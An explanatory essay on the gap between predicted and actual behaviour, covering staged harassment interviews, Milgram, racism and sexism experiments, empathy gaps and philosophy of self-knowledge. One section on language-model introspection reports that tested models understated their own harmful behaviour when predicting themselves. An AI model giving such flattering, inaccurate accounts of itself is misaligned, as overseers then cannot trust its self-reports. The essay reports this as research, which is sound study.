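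People can overestimate how much they will give and still be ranked correctly by their predictions. Suppose three people say they would give a street collector £10, £20 and £30, and later they give £2, £4 and £6. They overestimate their generosity fivefold, but the person who promised most also gives most. Someone who knew the usual exaggeration could predict each gift exactly by dividing the promise by five. If they instead give £30, £20 and £10, in that order, the average is exactly right but the ranking is backwards. Predictions about pressing a button can also be right in total but wrong for many individuals. If 66 of 100 people say they would press and 66 do, as few as 32 people may have predicted correctly.

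A survey is also useless for ranking respondents if they all give the same answer. All 32 Ohio students said they would vote, so their answers gave no way to identify the four who apparently did not.

Asking people to predict what they will do can make more predictions come true without changing how many people press. Suppose ten people press only because they said they would, and ten others hold back only because they said they wouldn't. Twenty more predictions come true, but the number of people who press stays the same, so a comparison with a group that wasn't asked shows no difference. Yamaguchi thinks this may be common. To observe it directly, researchers would need to know what each person would have done if nobody had asked.

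### Subjects that can be reset

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, how it would answer a prompt, then give it that prompt in a new session where it has no memory of the question. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on GPT-4o, Llama 70B and other models of the time. The models had to predict a property of their answer, such as its second letter, so that they couldn't succeed just by answering the prompt. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o improved from 33 to 49 percent on new sets of prompts. The researchers also trained each model on another model's behaviour, to see whether it could predict that model as well as the model predicted itself. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of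 the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did. But the models could not predict features of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable.

Later studies disagree about whether models know something about themselves that outsiders can't learn. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model explained its current behaviour better than an outside model could. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models and a different kind of prediction, the outsider did just as well. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection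 in AI*, found that models were no better at judging how random their own output settings were than at judging other models' settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder's models had an advantage, but note that the models may have got it by internally working out their answer to the prompt, which doesn't require monitoring their own states.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated Binder's training on four newer models. The training again improved predictions about single answers, in one case from 46 to 74 percent, but the models' knowledge of their general tendencies barely changed. In tests of twelve models, predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI systems in general, and the models understated their own harmful behaviour. Training a model on its own record also changed its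 behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. Using a fresh session keeps the prediction question from influencing the model's later answer, but it doesn't undo the changes from training. Christian and Mazor used fresh sessions to check a harder kind of prediction. They gave models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and asked what they would have decided if they hadn't known the applicant's race and gender. They then gave a fresh copy of the model the same case without those details. The models' guesses were further from the copy's answers than the decisions they made when they weren't asked to ignore anything.

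## How often do imagined words and deeds match real ones?

Unlike a language model, a person can't start afresh in a new session, so most experiments on human self-prediction describe an event to one group and stage it for another. The best-known ones concern moments when people like to think they would speak up or refuse, such as when an interviewer asks an offensive question or a scientist gives a cruel order. In most of them, far fewer people objected than had predicted they would. In an experiment on cheating, however, the people who were given the chance to cheat behaved better than the other group had predicted of themselves.

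### A job interview with three harassing questions

The closest test of what people would say is *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, by the American psychologists Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001). They asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine an interview for a research assistant job. A 32-year-old male interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether they think it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should.

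The researchers then advertised such a job on posters and in newspapers. Fifty women aged 18 to 39 came for an interview, not knowing that it was an experiment. A man in his early thirties asked each of them 13 ordinary questions, such as what she liked about research, while a hidden camera recorded her. He also asked the three harassing questions to only 25 of the women, chosen at random. He asked each of the others three questions that were merely odd, such as whether people found her morbid. (Another 39 women had helped choose the two sets so that they were about equally surprising.)

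| Response | Imagined (197 women) | Actual (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Ask why he wants to know, or say it is irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Answer without objecting | 32% | 52% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Tell him off, or say it is none of his business | 12% | 0% |
| Ask him to clarify the question | 6% | 20% |
| Report him to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |

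The columns add up to more than 100 percent because some women responded in several ways. The 40 percent who questioned the interviewer make the predictions look more accurate than they were. Most of these women politely asked why he wanted to know, but four in five of those who asked this waited until the end of the interview, when he invited questions and they had already answered all of his. Among the women who only imagined the interview, 26 percent expected to ask why and withhold their answer, but no applicant did that.

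Imagined and real feelings also differed. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27 percent mentioned anger and 2 percent mentioned fear. Among the applicants, 40 percent reported some fear and 16 percent reported anger. The more afraid an applicant was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger was almost unrelated to whether she did (0.05). The jump from 2 to 40 percent is probably exaggerated, because the applicants rated a list of feelings that included fear, whereas the other women seem to have described their feelings in their own words. The 25 applicants who heard the odd questions are a better comparison because they rated the same list. They reported significantly less fear, so the fear was not just nervousness about being interviewed.

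The harassed applicants also smiled more. Nearly everyone in both groups smiled at times with only the mouth, which doesn't express pleasure, but the harassed women held these smiles for a total of about 6.4 seconds, compared with 4.8 for the others. An interviewer could easily have concluded that they didn't mind the harassment.

With only 25 women, the zeros in the table are imprecise. If one in eight such applicants would refuse, a sample of 25 would still have about a 4 percent chance of including no refusals. The women who imagined the interview also differed from those who had a real one. They were younger on average, had not applied for a job, and read the harassing questions one after another, without the ordinary questions that made the real interview feel normal. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 68 percent to zero, but they may explain some of it.

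Later studies had similar results. In *Double Victimization in the Workplace* (Diekmann, Walker and colleagues, 2013), 47 business students read about the interview, and only 17 percent predicted that they would simply answer all three questions. *What Would a "Reasonable Person" Do?* (Morton, Dimitriou and Barreto, 2023) describes an experiment by Shelton and Stewart (2004) with a similar staged interview. Women again expected to object but stayed silent, especially when the job was desirable.

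### Sexist and racist remarks

Unlike the applicants, the women in an experiment published in 1999 had no job to lose. The psychologists Janet Swim and Lauri Hyers had female students talk with other students, some of whom were actors making sexist comments. In a version of the task that the textbook publisher Macmillan offers readers, four students take turns choosing which 12 of 30 people would be best suited to survive on a desert island. After someone picks an athletic trainer, a man replies, "Yeah, we definitely need to keep the women in shape."

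Other women predicted what they would do in that situation. According to Macmillan, 48 percent said they would comment on the remarks, but only 16 percent of the women who heard them did. Another 40 percent expected to show surprise, and 16 percent did. One percent thought they would ignore the remarks, but 55 percent did.

Accounts of this experiment disagree. *Sick of sexism*, a 2020 article in the University of Maine magazine *UMaine Today*, puts the share of women who directly confronted the remarks at 55 percent. That can't be true of all the women if only 16 percent commented. It may be true of those who had considered objecting, since Woodzicka and LaFrance report that 45 percent of them said nothing aloud.

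The magazine also describes a newer experiment, by Shelby Helwig and Shannon McCoy, in which women spoke up more often. The 140 participants, all women, believed they were on a hiring committee with two men, whom they could hear over an intercom but not see. In the sexist version of the discussion, the men preferred a less qualified man to the woman the participant had chosen, and their remarks grew more sexist with each round. Sixty-five percent of the women objected in some way, but only once the remarks had become blatant. Most of them said that gender shouldn't affect the decision, and 12 percent called the remarks sexist.

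Helwig and McCoy collected no predictions, so their experiment can't show how accurately women would have predicted their own responses. It does show how much the rate of speaking up depends on the setup. These women were anonymous, out of the men's sight, and defending someone else. Their private reactions could also differ from what they told the men. When the women thought the men couldn't hear them, they said things like "I am livid". A woman who had predicted that she would be furious would have been right, even if she then told the men only that they should look at the qualifications. McCoy told the magazine that she couldn't imagine not confronting such men, but that she doesn't always speak up when something similar happens to her, even though this is her field of study.

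In an experiment on racism, people seem to have mispredicted their feelings as well. Yong (2009), in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, describes how the psychologist Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues recruited 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half of them each sat in a room with a black actor and a white actor who posed as fellow participants. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee while leaving the room. The white actor then said nothing, complained about "black people", or used a racist slur. When the black actor came back, everyone filled in a mood questionnaire, and the volunteer picked one of the two as a partner for a word task. The other 60 volunteers only heard about these events and predicted how they would respond.

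The volunteers who imagined the scene expected either remark to upset them a great deal. Those who were in the room reported no more distress after a racist remark than after no remark. Between 10 and 20 percent of the people who imagined the scene said they would choose the white actor, but 63 percent of those in the room did. Kawakami also showed some people a video of the scene, filmed from the volunteer's seat, but their predictions were no better. Only 17 percent expected to choose the white actor, while 73 percent of people did when the scene was real.

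People could have many reasons for choosing a partner, so picking the white actor doesn't prove that someone tolerated the remark. But if the remark had put people off, those who heard it should have chosen the white actor less often than those who didn't. They chose the white actor more often, according to Nicholson, reporting for Scientific American. That comparison is fairly weak, because 60 people divided among three versions leaves only about 20 in each. The volunteers may also have played down their distress on the form, which they filled in beside the two actors. Nobody asked them to respond to the remark, so the experiment tested what they felt and did but not what they would have said.

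No other laboratory seems to have repeated Kawakami's experiment. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed research on predicted and actual responses to racism and sexism, and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. Two of the three had worked on the 2009 study, so their conclusion isn't an independent check on it.

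### Obeying and reporting

The most famous predictions of this kind concern the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65 percent) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

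W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter that shares its title with Milgram's 1974 book, reports that a group of psychiatrists Milgram asked expected fewer than 1 percent of participants to give the maximum shock. In his book, Milgram also describes asking 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults when they themselves would stop, and all of them said before the end. These self-predictions were about as inaccurate as the psychiatrists' predictions about strangers.

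The people who made these predictions came from a different population than the men who gave the shocks. Critics have argued that some of the men suspected the shocks were fake. If so, those men didn't face the case that the others had imagined. Obedience also varied a good deal with how the experiment was set up. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end. Someone who predicts that she would stop is therefore more likely to be right about some versions than others.

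In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012), an experimenter told students at a Dutch university about a sensory deprivation study that had badly frightened earlier participants, then asked them to write an enthusiastic message encouraging other students to take part. They could write it, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee using a form in the next room. Of 149 students, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and about 9 percent reported him.

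The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only about 4 percent said they would comply, while roughly 32 percent expected to refuse and almost 65 percent expected to report him. If the two groups were alike, no more than about 27 percent can have predicted their own response correctly. At most 4 percent could have been right about complying, because only 4 percent predicted it. At most 14 percent could have been right about refusing and 9 percent about reporting, because no more than that did so in the real situation.

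Students who read a question about reporting misconduct already know that somebody regards the request as misconduct, whereas students in the laboratory had to recognise this themselves while a scientist was asking for their help. Some of those who complied may never have considered reporting the experimenter, which makes the comparison less fair as a test of courage. It is still informative about self-prediction, because people who imagine a real situation also tend to assume that they would notice what was wrong with it.

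### Cheating less than expected

People sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave some people a mathematics test on a computer that would show the answer if they pressed a key, and asked others to predict how much they themselves would cheat on it. The people who took the test cheated significantly less than the others predicted. They also showed more physical arousal, measured from their sweating, breathing and heartbeat, and this statistically accounted for the difference in cheating.

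This was a single experiment with a rather harmless kind of cheating. It is easy to admit that one might look up the answer to a sum, and some people may even have overstated their dishonesty to seem candid. Wearing sensors could also have made the people taking the test feel watched. Even so, the result shows that people don't always imagine themselves behaving better than they do.

Other studies do fit that rule. Diekmann and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how likely they were to buy daffodils for a cancer charity, give money to other good causes, or cooperate when selfishness would pay. But they also cite a negotiation experiment in which people who imagined a very competitive opponent expected to compete fiercely, while those who faced one became timid and made concessions. Vanity about one's morals doesn't explain that error very well, because driving a hard bargain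 isn't especially virtuous.

Most of these results fit a different description, that people comply with whoever is in charge, or with the rules of the occasion, more than they expect to. This description fits the interview, the obedience experiments, the negotiation and the mathematics test, where following the rules meant not looking at the answers. It doesn't fit Sherman's charity experiment, where people greatly overestimated how often they would agree to collect money. Perhaps it is easier to turn down a stranger on the telephone.

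### How many people were wrong about themselves

In the experiments in the table below, one group of people predicted their response to an event and another group experienced it. The totals therefore show group-level mismatch, the difference between the share of people who imagine a response and the share who give it. If both groups would have behaved alike, at least that share of the predictors were wrong, as in the example of the button.

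| Response | Imagined | Actual | Fewest people wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harassing question | 68% | 0% | 68% |
| Ignore sexist remarks | 1% | 55% | 54% |
| Choose the white actor (predicted from the video) | 17% | 73% | 56% |
| Obey Milgram's experimenter to the end | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Comply with the request to recruit students | 4% | 77% | 73% |

These error rates are high, but the totals can't show whether people who expected to object were more likely to do so than people who didn't expect to.

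When researchers have compared predictions and behaviour in the same people, the predictions have sometimes looked much more accurate. Diekmann and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Vallone and others, in which people who were completely certain they would do something did it 77 percent of the time. They were overconfident, but their predictions were still useful. That study asked students about fairly ordinary events in their lives, with which people have experience. Researchers stage harassment and cruel orders partly because they expect people to mispredict their responses, so averaging these experiments would exaggerate how often people are wrong about themselves in general.

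### Harassment outside the laboratory

For ethical reasons, the staged interview could include only mild harassment. To learn about more serious cases, Morton and colleagues surveyed people who had experienced sexual harassment and compared their answers with those of people who only imagined it. Their first survey had 415 respondents of all genders, and their second had 589 women. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as harassment, then selected what they had done, or thought they would do, from a list. These are some of the results from the second survey:

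| Response | Imagined (288 women) | Remembered (301 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11.1% | 49.8% |
| Tell friends or family | 63.9% | 49.5% |
| Contact the police | 28.1% | 3.3% |
| Contact human resources | 28.1% | 1.0% |
| Confront the harasser | 10.1% | 15.6% |

People greatly overestimated how often they would make an official report, but not how often they would confront the harasser. In the first survey, there was no reliable difference between how many women imagined confronting him and how many remembered doing so. In the second, more women remembered confronting him than imagined it. This seems to conflict with the interview experiment. One possible reason is that 46 percent of the women who had been harassed described a stranger, and it may be easier to confront a stranger than someone who is deciding whether to hire you. Some women may also have remembered their responses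 as bolder than they were. Woodzicka and LaFrance warn that people who look back on harassment may report what they wish they had done.

The two groups were often thinking about different events, too. Among the women who imagined harassment, 87.5 percent had the workplace in mind, though they could choose more than one setting. Only 26 percent of the women with experience described something that had happened at work. A woman harassed by a stranger on the street can't report him to human resources, so part of the difference between the groups' responses comes from the setting rather than from women misjudging themselves. Morton and colleagues' main results held up when they took account of how unpleasant the events were, but that doesn't correct for where the events happened.

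They also asked what people had needed afterwards. Both groups rated safety most important and justice least important, so the women who imagined harassment ranked the needs roughly correctly. But they overestimated how strongly they would feel each need, especially the need for justice. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected to rate it 4.98 on average, while the women who had been harassed rated it 3.56. Someone who feels little need for justice has less reason to go to the police and may be content with getting away.

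### Blaming people who stayed silent

In 1991 the law professor Anita Hill told the United States Senate that Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually harassed her years earlier when he was her boss. She had made no formal complaint at the time, so many people doubted her. Woodzicka and LaFrance recall that many women insisted they would certainly have reported him. If such predictions are usually too bold, people may be blaming victims for failing to do what they would not have done themselves.

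Diekmann and colleagues tested whether people who expect to resist harassment think less of someone who didn't. They told their 47 business students about Karen, an applicant who, like every applicant in the staged interview, had answered all three harassing questions. The students wrote down what they would have done in her place, rated their impression of her from 1 to 7, and said how strongly they would recommend her for the job. The researchers ranked the predicted responses on a 13-step scale, from answering every question to telling the interviewer off. For each step up the scale, a student's impression of Karen was 0.11 points lower on average. At that rate, a student who expected to tell the interviewer off would rate Karen about 1.3 points lower than one who expected to answer every question.

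The same pattern appeared among 81 women, average age 35, recruited online. Women who predicted bolder responses thought less of Karen and were less willing to recommend her or to work with her on a project that would affect their own performance review. So a victim who stays silent may lose a job offer or a colleague's cooperation because other women overestimate their own courage.

These correlations have another possible explanation. A woman who thinks that people ought to stand up to harassment may both expect to do so herself and think less of those who don't. Her low opinion of Karen would then come from a verdict about the case rather than a prediction about herself. Asking women for the prediction just before the ratings could also have encouraged them to use themselves as the standard.

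Two further experiments tested whether the blame could be changed. In one, 52 women read that the applicant had either answered the questions or refused to. Beforehand, some of them had imagined applying for such a job and thought about how much they wanted it. This exercise raised the average impression of the applicant who answered from 2.92 to 4.38, while the applicant who refused got about 5.3 either way. The same exercise had made other women less likely to predict that they would walk out of the interview or tell the man it was none of his business. These results suggest that more modest self-predictions lead to less blame, although the researchers didn't measure both in the same women, and each group in the blame experiment had only about 13 women.

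In the other experiment, 101 women read about Karen, some of them after writing about a time when someone intimidated them at work. Those who recalled doing nothing about it gave her an average of 3.97, those who recalled taking action gave her 2.92, and those who hadn't recalled anything gave her 3.38. Women seem to have been more sympathetic because they remembered doing nothing, rather than simply because they had been in a similar position.

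This kind of blame can also affect legal cases. Morton and colleagues point out that courts assess complaints of harassment partly by asking what a "reasonable person" would have done, and that onlookers tend to answer by imagining themselves in the situation. They propose relying instead on what people who have been harassed actually did, which would prevent a juror from treating silence as evidence that nothing happened or that the victim didn't mind. This would not settle every question of blame, because a common response can still be wrong. Most of the Dutch students, for example, agreed to recruit others for a study they had heard was harmful.

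## Why do imagined and real responses come apart?

A woman who wrongly predicts that she will refuse to answer a harassing interview question may do so for several reasons. She may not have pictured the ordinary questions that came first, or may have been too calm to appreciate how frightened she would be. She may have answered loosely because she never expected to face such an interview. She may have thought about her own character and ignored what most people do. Or she may have been stating what she thinks a person should say, rather than predicting what she would say. Several of these explanations can apply at once, but they don't all imply errors in the same direction, so cases in which people behaved better than they predicted help to tell them apart.

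### Missing detail

A description leaves out most of what a person would notice in the real situation, so she has to fill the gaps herself. If she gets them wrong, she may give a sensible answer about a different case. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues tested this in *What we say and what we do* (2012) by giving 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could spend part of £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, or the full £1 to prevent it. At the end, the volunteer pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number up to ten, so someone who spent nothing might take home £200. The volunteers had met the other person, who secretly worked for the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock. They watched films of that person's hand receiving shocks and believed they were live.

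Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they imagined keeping £1.53, whereas the volunteers kept £12.52. Only 7 percent of the readers said they would keep any money, but every volunteer kept some. The researchers had already excluded four people who doubted the shocks were real. The 15 volunteers who were most convinced kept £11.75 on average.

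The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the readers seem to have faced an all-or-nothing choice. The description asked whether they would spend the £20 to stop every shock or keep it. The average and spread of their answers are exactly what we would get if two kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. The volunteers could compromise in every round, and on average they spent £7.48. Still, any volunteer could have prevented every shock by spending £1 each time, and none did.

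The researchers then asked new groups to imagine the experiment in more detail. One group of 63 people read a longer description. Another 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. A last group of 15 did the same after meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock. The more detail people had, the more money they kept, and the last group kept about as much as the volunteers with real money. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a difference of two or three pounds. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2012) reports a brain-scanning experiment in which the same 14 people made both real choices and imaginary ones in this detailed format. They kept £15.77 when the choices were real and £14.45 when imaginary.

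The meeting and the sample shock provide the cleanest evidence about missing detail, because people made the same 20 choices on the same screens with or without them. People kept more money after the meeting and the shock, which is a little surprising, since one might expect people to be kinder to someone they have met. Perhaps the sample shock reassured them. The volunteers with real money rated it about 3 out of 10 for pain, and someone who only reads about "painful" shocks may imagine worse.

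If so, missing detail doesn't bias people's predictions in a particular direction, and a stronger sample shock might have made people more generous. But FeldmanHall and colleagues think there is a direction, because people who lack details fall back on their most prominent principle, which in this case is not to harm others.

### Missing emotion

A calm person may know that a situation would embarrass her and still underestimate how much she would give up to escape it. The American economist George Loewenstein called this kind of mistake an empathy gap, the tendency of calm people to misjudge how they will act when afraid, embarrassed or otherwise aroused. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* by offering students small sums to perform in public.

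In one experiment, researchers asked students whether they would tell their class a funny story in five days' time for $2. Ten of 30 students said yes. When the day came, six of the ten backed out, and no one who had said no changed their mind. Another 31 students answered the same question just after watching 82 seconds of the horror film *The Shining*. Two said yes, and neither told a story. The film had nothing to do with telling stories, but it made students much less likely to predict that they would tell one.

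Another experiment used different people for the imagined and real choices. Students heard James Brown's "Sex Machine" and considered dancing to it alone in front of the class for $2. Of 61 students who really had the choice, two agreed. Of 52 who only imagined it, 17 said they would dance. Another 90 imagined the choice after a film clip that made them frightened or angry, and 11 said they would dance. All three groups also named the lowest payment they would accept. The average was about $33 for students who really had the choice, $9 for those who only imagined it, and $17 for those who imagined it after a film clip.

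The researchers also found that people made bolder predictions after exercise. They asked 48 people at a university gym to imagine being offered $5 to dance in front of a group of students. Half of those about to exercise said they would do it, compared with 79 percent of those who had just finished. Exercise reduces anxiety, so people may have found it harder to imagine being nervous. But the researchers never made a real offer, so they could only assume that the bolder predictions were less accurate.

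To check whether fear simply makes people less willing to do anything, Van Boven and colleagues also asked students whether they would type up two recorded interviews for $5, which is tedious but not embarrassing. Frightened students agreed about as often as calm ones (45 and 50 percent). They were less willing to dance (12 percent, compared with 27.5 percent of calm students), although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

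Even so, the film may not have helped anyone better understand their future behaviour. It may just have made people dislike the thought of performing, which happened to make their answers more accurate because most people really do refuse to dance. The researchers concede that they can't separate these possibilities.

The empathy gap also seems to conflict with the experiment on racist remarks, where people expected to be more upset than they were. Van Boven and colleagues reply that people can overestimate a feeling while underestimating its effect on what they do. A student who is nervous about dancing can get rid of the feeling by declining, but she tends not to foresee how strongly she will want to decline. Another reason people overestimate their future feelings, according to Rimma Teper, who led the experiment on cheating, is focalism, which means concentrating on the event itself and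 forgetting everything else that will be going on.

When people imagine buying something, they typically say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, considered how the empathy gap might reverse this bias when people pay to avoid something disgusting. Let *P* be how much people underestimate the pain of paying, and *D* how much they underestimate the disgust. Their imagined bid should exceed their real bid by roughly *aP* − *bD*, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each feeling affects the bid. The imagined bid will therefore be too high if people mainly underestimate the pain of paying, and too low if they mainly underestimate the disgust. Kang and Camerer thought the second case more plausible, because disgust is a bodily reaction that is hard to summon at will.

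In one experiment, 27 people saw pictures of 50 foods, such as pigs' feet and large dollops of wasabi, and could bid up to $4 to avoid eating each one. After the real bids, a computer picked one food and a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that price paid it, and anyone who had bid less had to eat two or three spoonfuls. The average bid was $1.63 when people imagined these rules and $1.92 when the rules applied, so people had mainly underestimated the disgust. Everyone made the imagined bids first, so seeing the food a second time might explain some of the increase.

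In the same data, imagined bids predicted individual differences in real bids well. People who bid more than others in imagination also tended to make higher real bids, with a correlation of 0.74. This is probably about as easy as self-prediction gets, because people were judging their own tastes in food, minutes apart.

### No expectation of having to do it

People who think a question is purely hypothetical have little reason to answer accurately. Armor and Sackett (2006), in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, studied this by asking students how well they would do at a task. Some knew they were about to do it. The others thought they were only evaluating it but then had to do it too, so the researchers could check everyone's prediction.

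The first task was a scavenger hunt with 30 minutes to find up to 32 objects on campus. The second, used in two experiments, was a test of 20 difficult verbal questions from an exam for graduate school. In the later experiment, the researchers told some students that they would mark their own tests. They told others that nobody at the university would see their scores, and had them seal their answers in an envelope addressed to the testing company.

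| Task | What students expected | Average overestimate | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | Only to evaluate it | 5.8 objects | 0.44 |
| Scavenger hunt | To do it | −0.8 objects | 0.76 |
| Verbal test | Only to evaluate it | 2.5 questions | 0.05 |
| Verbal test | To take it | 0.0 questions | 0.52 |
| Verbal test, repeated | Only to evaluate it | 4.4 questions | −0.14 |
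| Verbal test, repeated | To take it without learning their score | 2.2 questions | 0.57 |
| Verbal test, repeated | To take it and mark it | 1.0 question | 0.45 |

Students who didn't expect to take the test overestimated their scores, and their predictions were useless for telling strong students from weak ones. Predictions by students who expected the test were much better in both respects. The correlation of 0.44 for the unexpected scavenger hunt is inflated because a few students came back late with extra objects, and it drops to 0.33 after a correction for time.

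The students who sealed their answers in an envelope had no reason to fear that someone would hold a boastful prediction against them, yet their predictions were about as accurate as those of students who would mark their own tests. Accuracy seems to depend on expecting to do the task, rather than on expecting anyone to learn the result.

Armor and Sackett think people picture a hypothetical task more abstractly than a real one. The students who didn't expect to take the test remembered fewer details about it, but considered it more important to do well. Thinking harder doesn't seem to be enough to correct this. In another experiment, where nobody took the test, people's predictions were no different when they first listed factors that might affect their performance. Imagining taking the test on the spot lowered the average prediction from 15.0 correct answers to 13.6. That was still too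 high, since students in the earlier experiments had averaged about 10.

These are predictions about skill, and people don't choose how many words they know, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to whether someone would speak up or help. The story-telling experiment suggests that expecting to act isn't always enough. The students who volunteered knew they would have to perform in five days, and most of them still backed out.

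### Seeing oneself as an exception

A student who wants to know whether she will buy a daffodil for charity could ask how many students usually do. Instead, she tends to ask how generous she is. The American psychologists Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, investigated whether people who expect to be kinder than their peers are too optimistic about themselves or too cynical about everyone else. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these figures from their experiments:

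| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner when betrayal would pay | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People were right, or nearly right, about others and much too optimistic about themselves. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions about themselves did help to distinguish voters from non-voters. But strangers who received five facts about a student's view of the election predicted whether that student would vote about as well as the student did, even though the student knew her own habits. The correlations were 0.48 for the strangers and 0.51 for the students.

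Dunning thinks people understand how circumstances affect behaviour but exempt themselves. In a study he ran with the psychologist Emily Balcetis, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students who only heard about this said they were about 90 percent likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They thought being in a group would reduce the share of other students who helped from 72 to 50 percent. The actual share fell from 50 to 23 percent. The students overestimated how helpful others would be but were nearly right about the effect of the group, which they did not apply when predicting their own behaviour.

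This mistake may depend partly on upbringing. At a summer school on Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they and others would give away. British children and others from more individualist countries gave far fewer than they had predicted for themselves. Children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted how many their peers would give.

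People can also be wrong about how others will behave. The psychiatrists who predicted how many people would obey Milgram were wildly wrong. FeldmanHall and colleagues described their shock experiment to 88 people and asked whether others would inflict more or less harm when it was real than when they imagined it. Seventy-four percent expected less harm in the real version, but participants inflicted more. People have seen many others vote or walk past a charity stall, and can use that knowledge to correct predictions about themselves, but very few have watched anyone let a stranger be shocked for £20.

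### Answering what is right to say

The explanations so far assume that people try to forecast their response and do it badly. The work of two philosophers suggests that they may be doing something else. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans considered how someone answers the question "Do you think there will be a third world war?" She thinks about armies, alliances and so on, rather than searching her mind for a belief. If she concludes that there will be a war, she says that she thinks so. She uses the same evidence to answer whether she thinks there will be a war as she would to answer whether there will be one.

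The philosopher Richard Moran developed this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argued that a person can answer in this way because her beliefs and intentions are up to her, in the sense that she settles them by considering the reasons. If someone asks whether you will come to dinner on Friday, you usually decide and then report your decision, rather than estimating the odds from how often you have accepted in the past.

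The two philosophers' account extends easily to "what would you say?", though neither was trying to explain experiments on self-prediction. A reader who imagines being the surgeon in Transplant weighs the reasons for and against operating, finds those against it stronger, and answers "I would say no." She has made up her mind about the case, and her answer commits her to a view. Someone who disagrees will probably argue that the operation is right. It would be odd to object that people like her usually give in.

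This explains why such answers leave out so much that affects behaviour. When people deliberate, they consider reasons. An applicant's fear is not a reason to tell an interviewer about her boyfriend, so she won't consider it when she thinks about what to tell him, though it may well decide what she does. Woodzicka and LaFrance asked women how they would react, not how they should, but such instructions may not help much. A woman who works out what she would do by asking what makes sense to do can follow them sincerely and still give the same answer to both questions.

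Some indirect evidence suggests that people's answers are partly commitments. Committing to something gives a person a new reason to do it, whereas merely predicting it needn't affect her. That would explain why Sherman's question about collecting for charity led more people to agree later. In the experiment with the funny story, four students in the calm group went through with it. None of the frightened students did, and most of them had predicted that they wouldn't. Dunning also describes research on a service that helps people keep to a budget. People expected it to make almost no difference to them, because they thought what mattered was how firmly they intended to save. But it made people about 11 percent more likely to reach their goals.

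But the account has limits. Someone can use Evans's method to find out what she thinks now, but not whether she would still think so after months of treating the five patients. Moran discusses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a gambler has sincerely resolved to stop. If the gambler considers only his reasons, he will conclude that he won't play tonight, but his record suggests that he will. Moran doesn't think the gambler should ignore this evidence. But if the gambler treats his resolution only as more evidence about what he will do, he is no longer fully resolved to stop.

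Some people do separate the two questions, as Caplan's reader Danyzn did. The account also doesn't apply to the scavenger hunt, because nobody can predict how many objects she will find by deciding how many it would be right to find.

### What brain scans add

People's imagined and real choices differ even though they seem to use the same brain system for both. Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, scanned people while they made real and imaginary purchases. In both cases, parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, were more active the more someone valued a product. The response was stronger when the purchase was real, which suggests that the system responds less when nothing is at stake.

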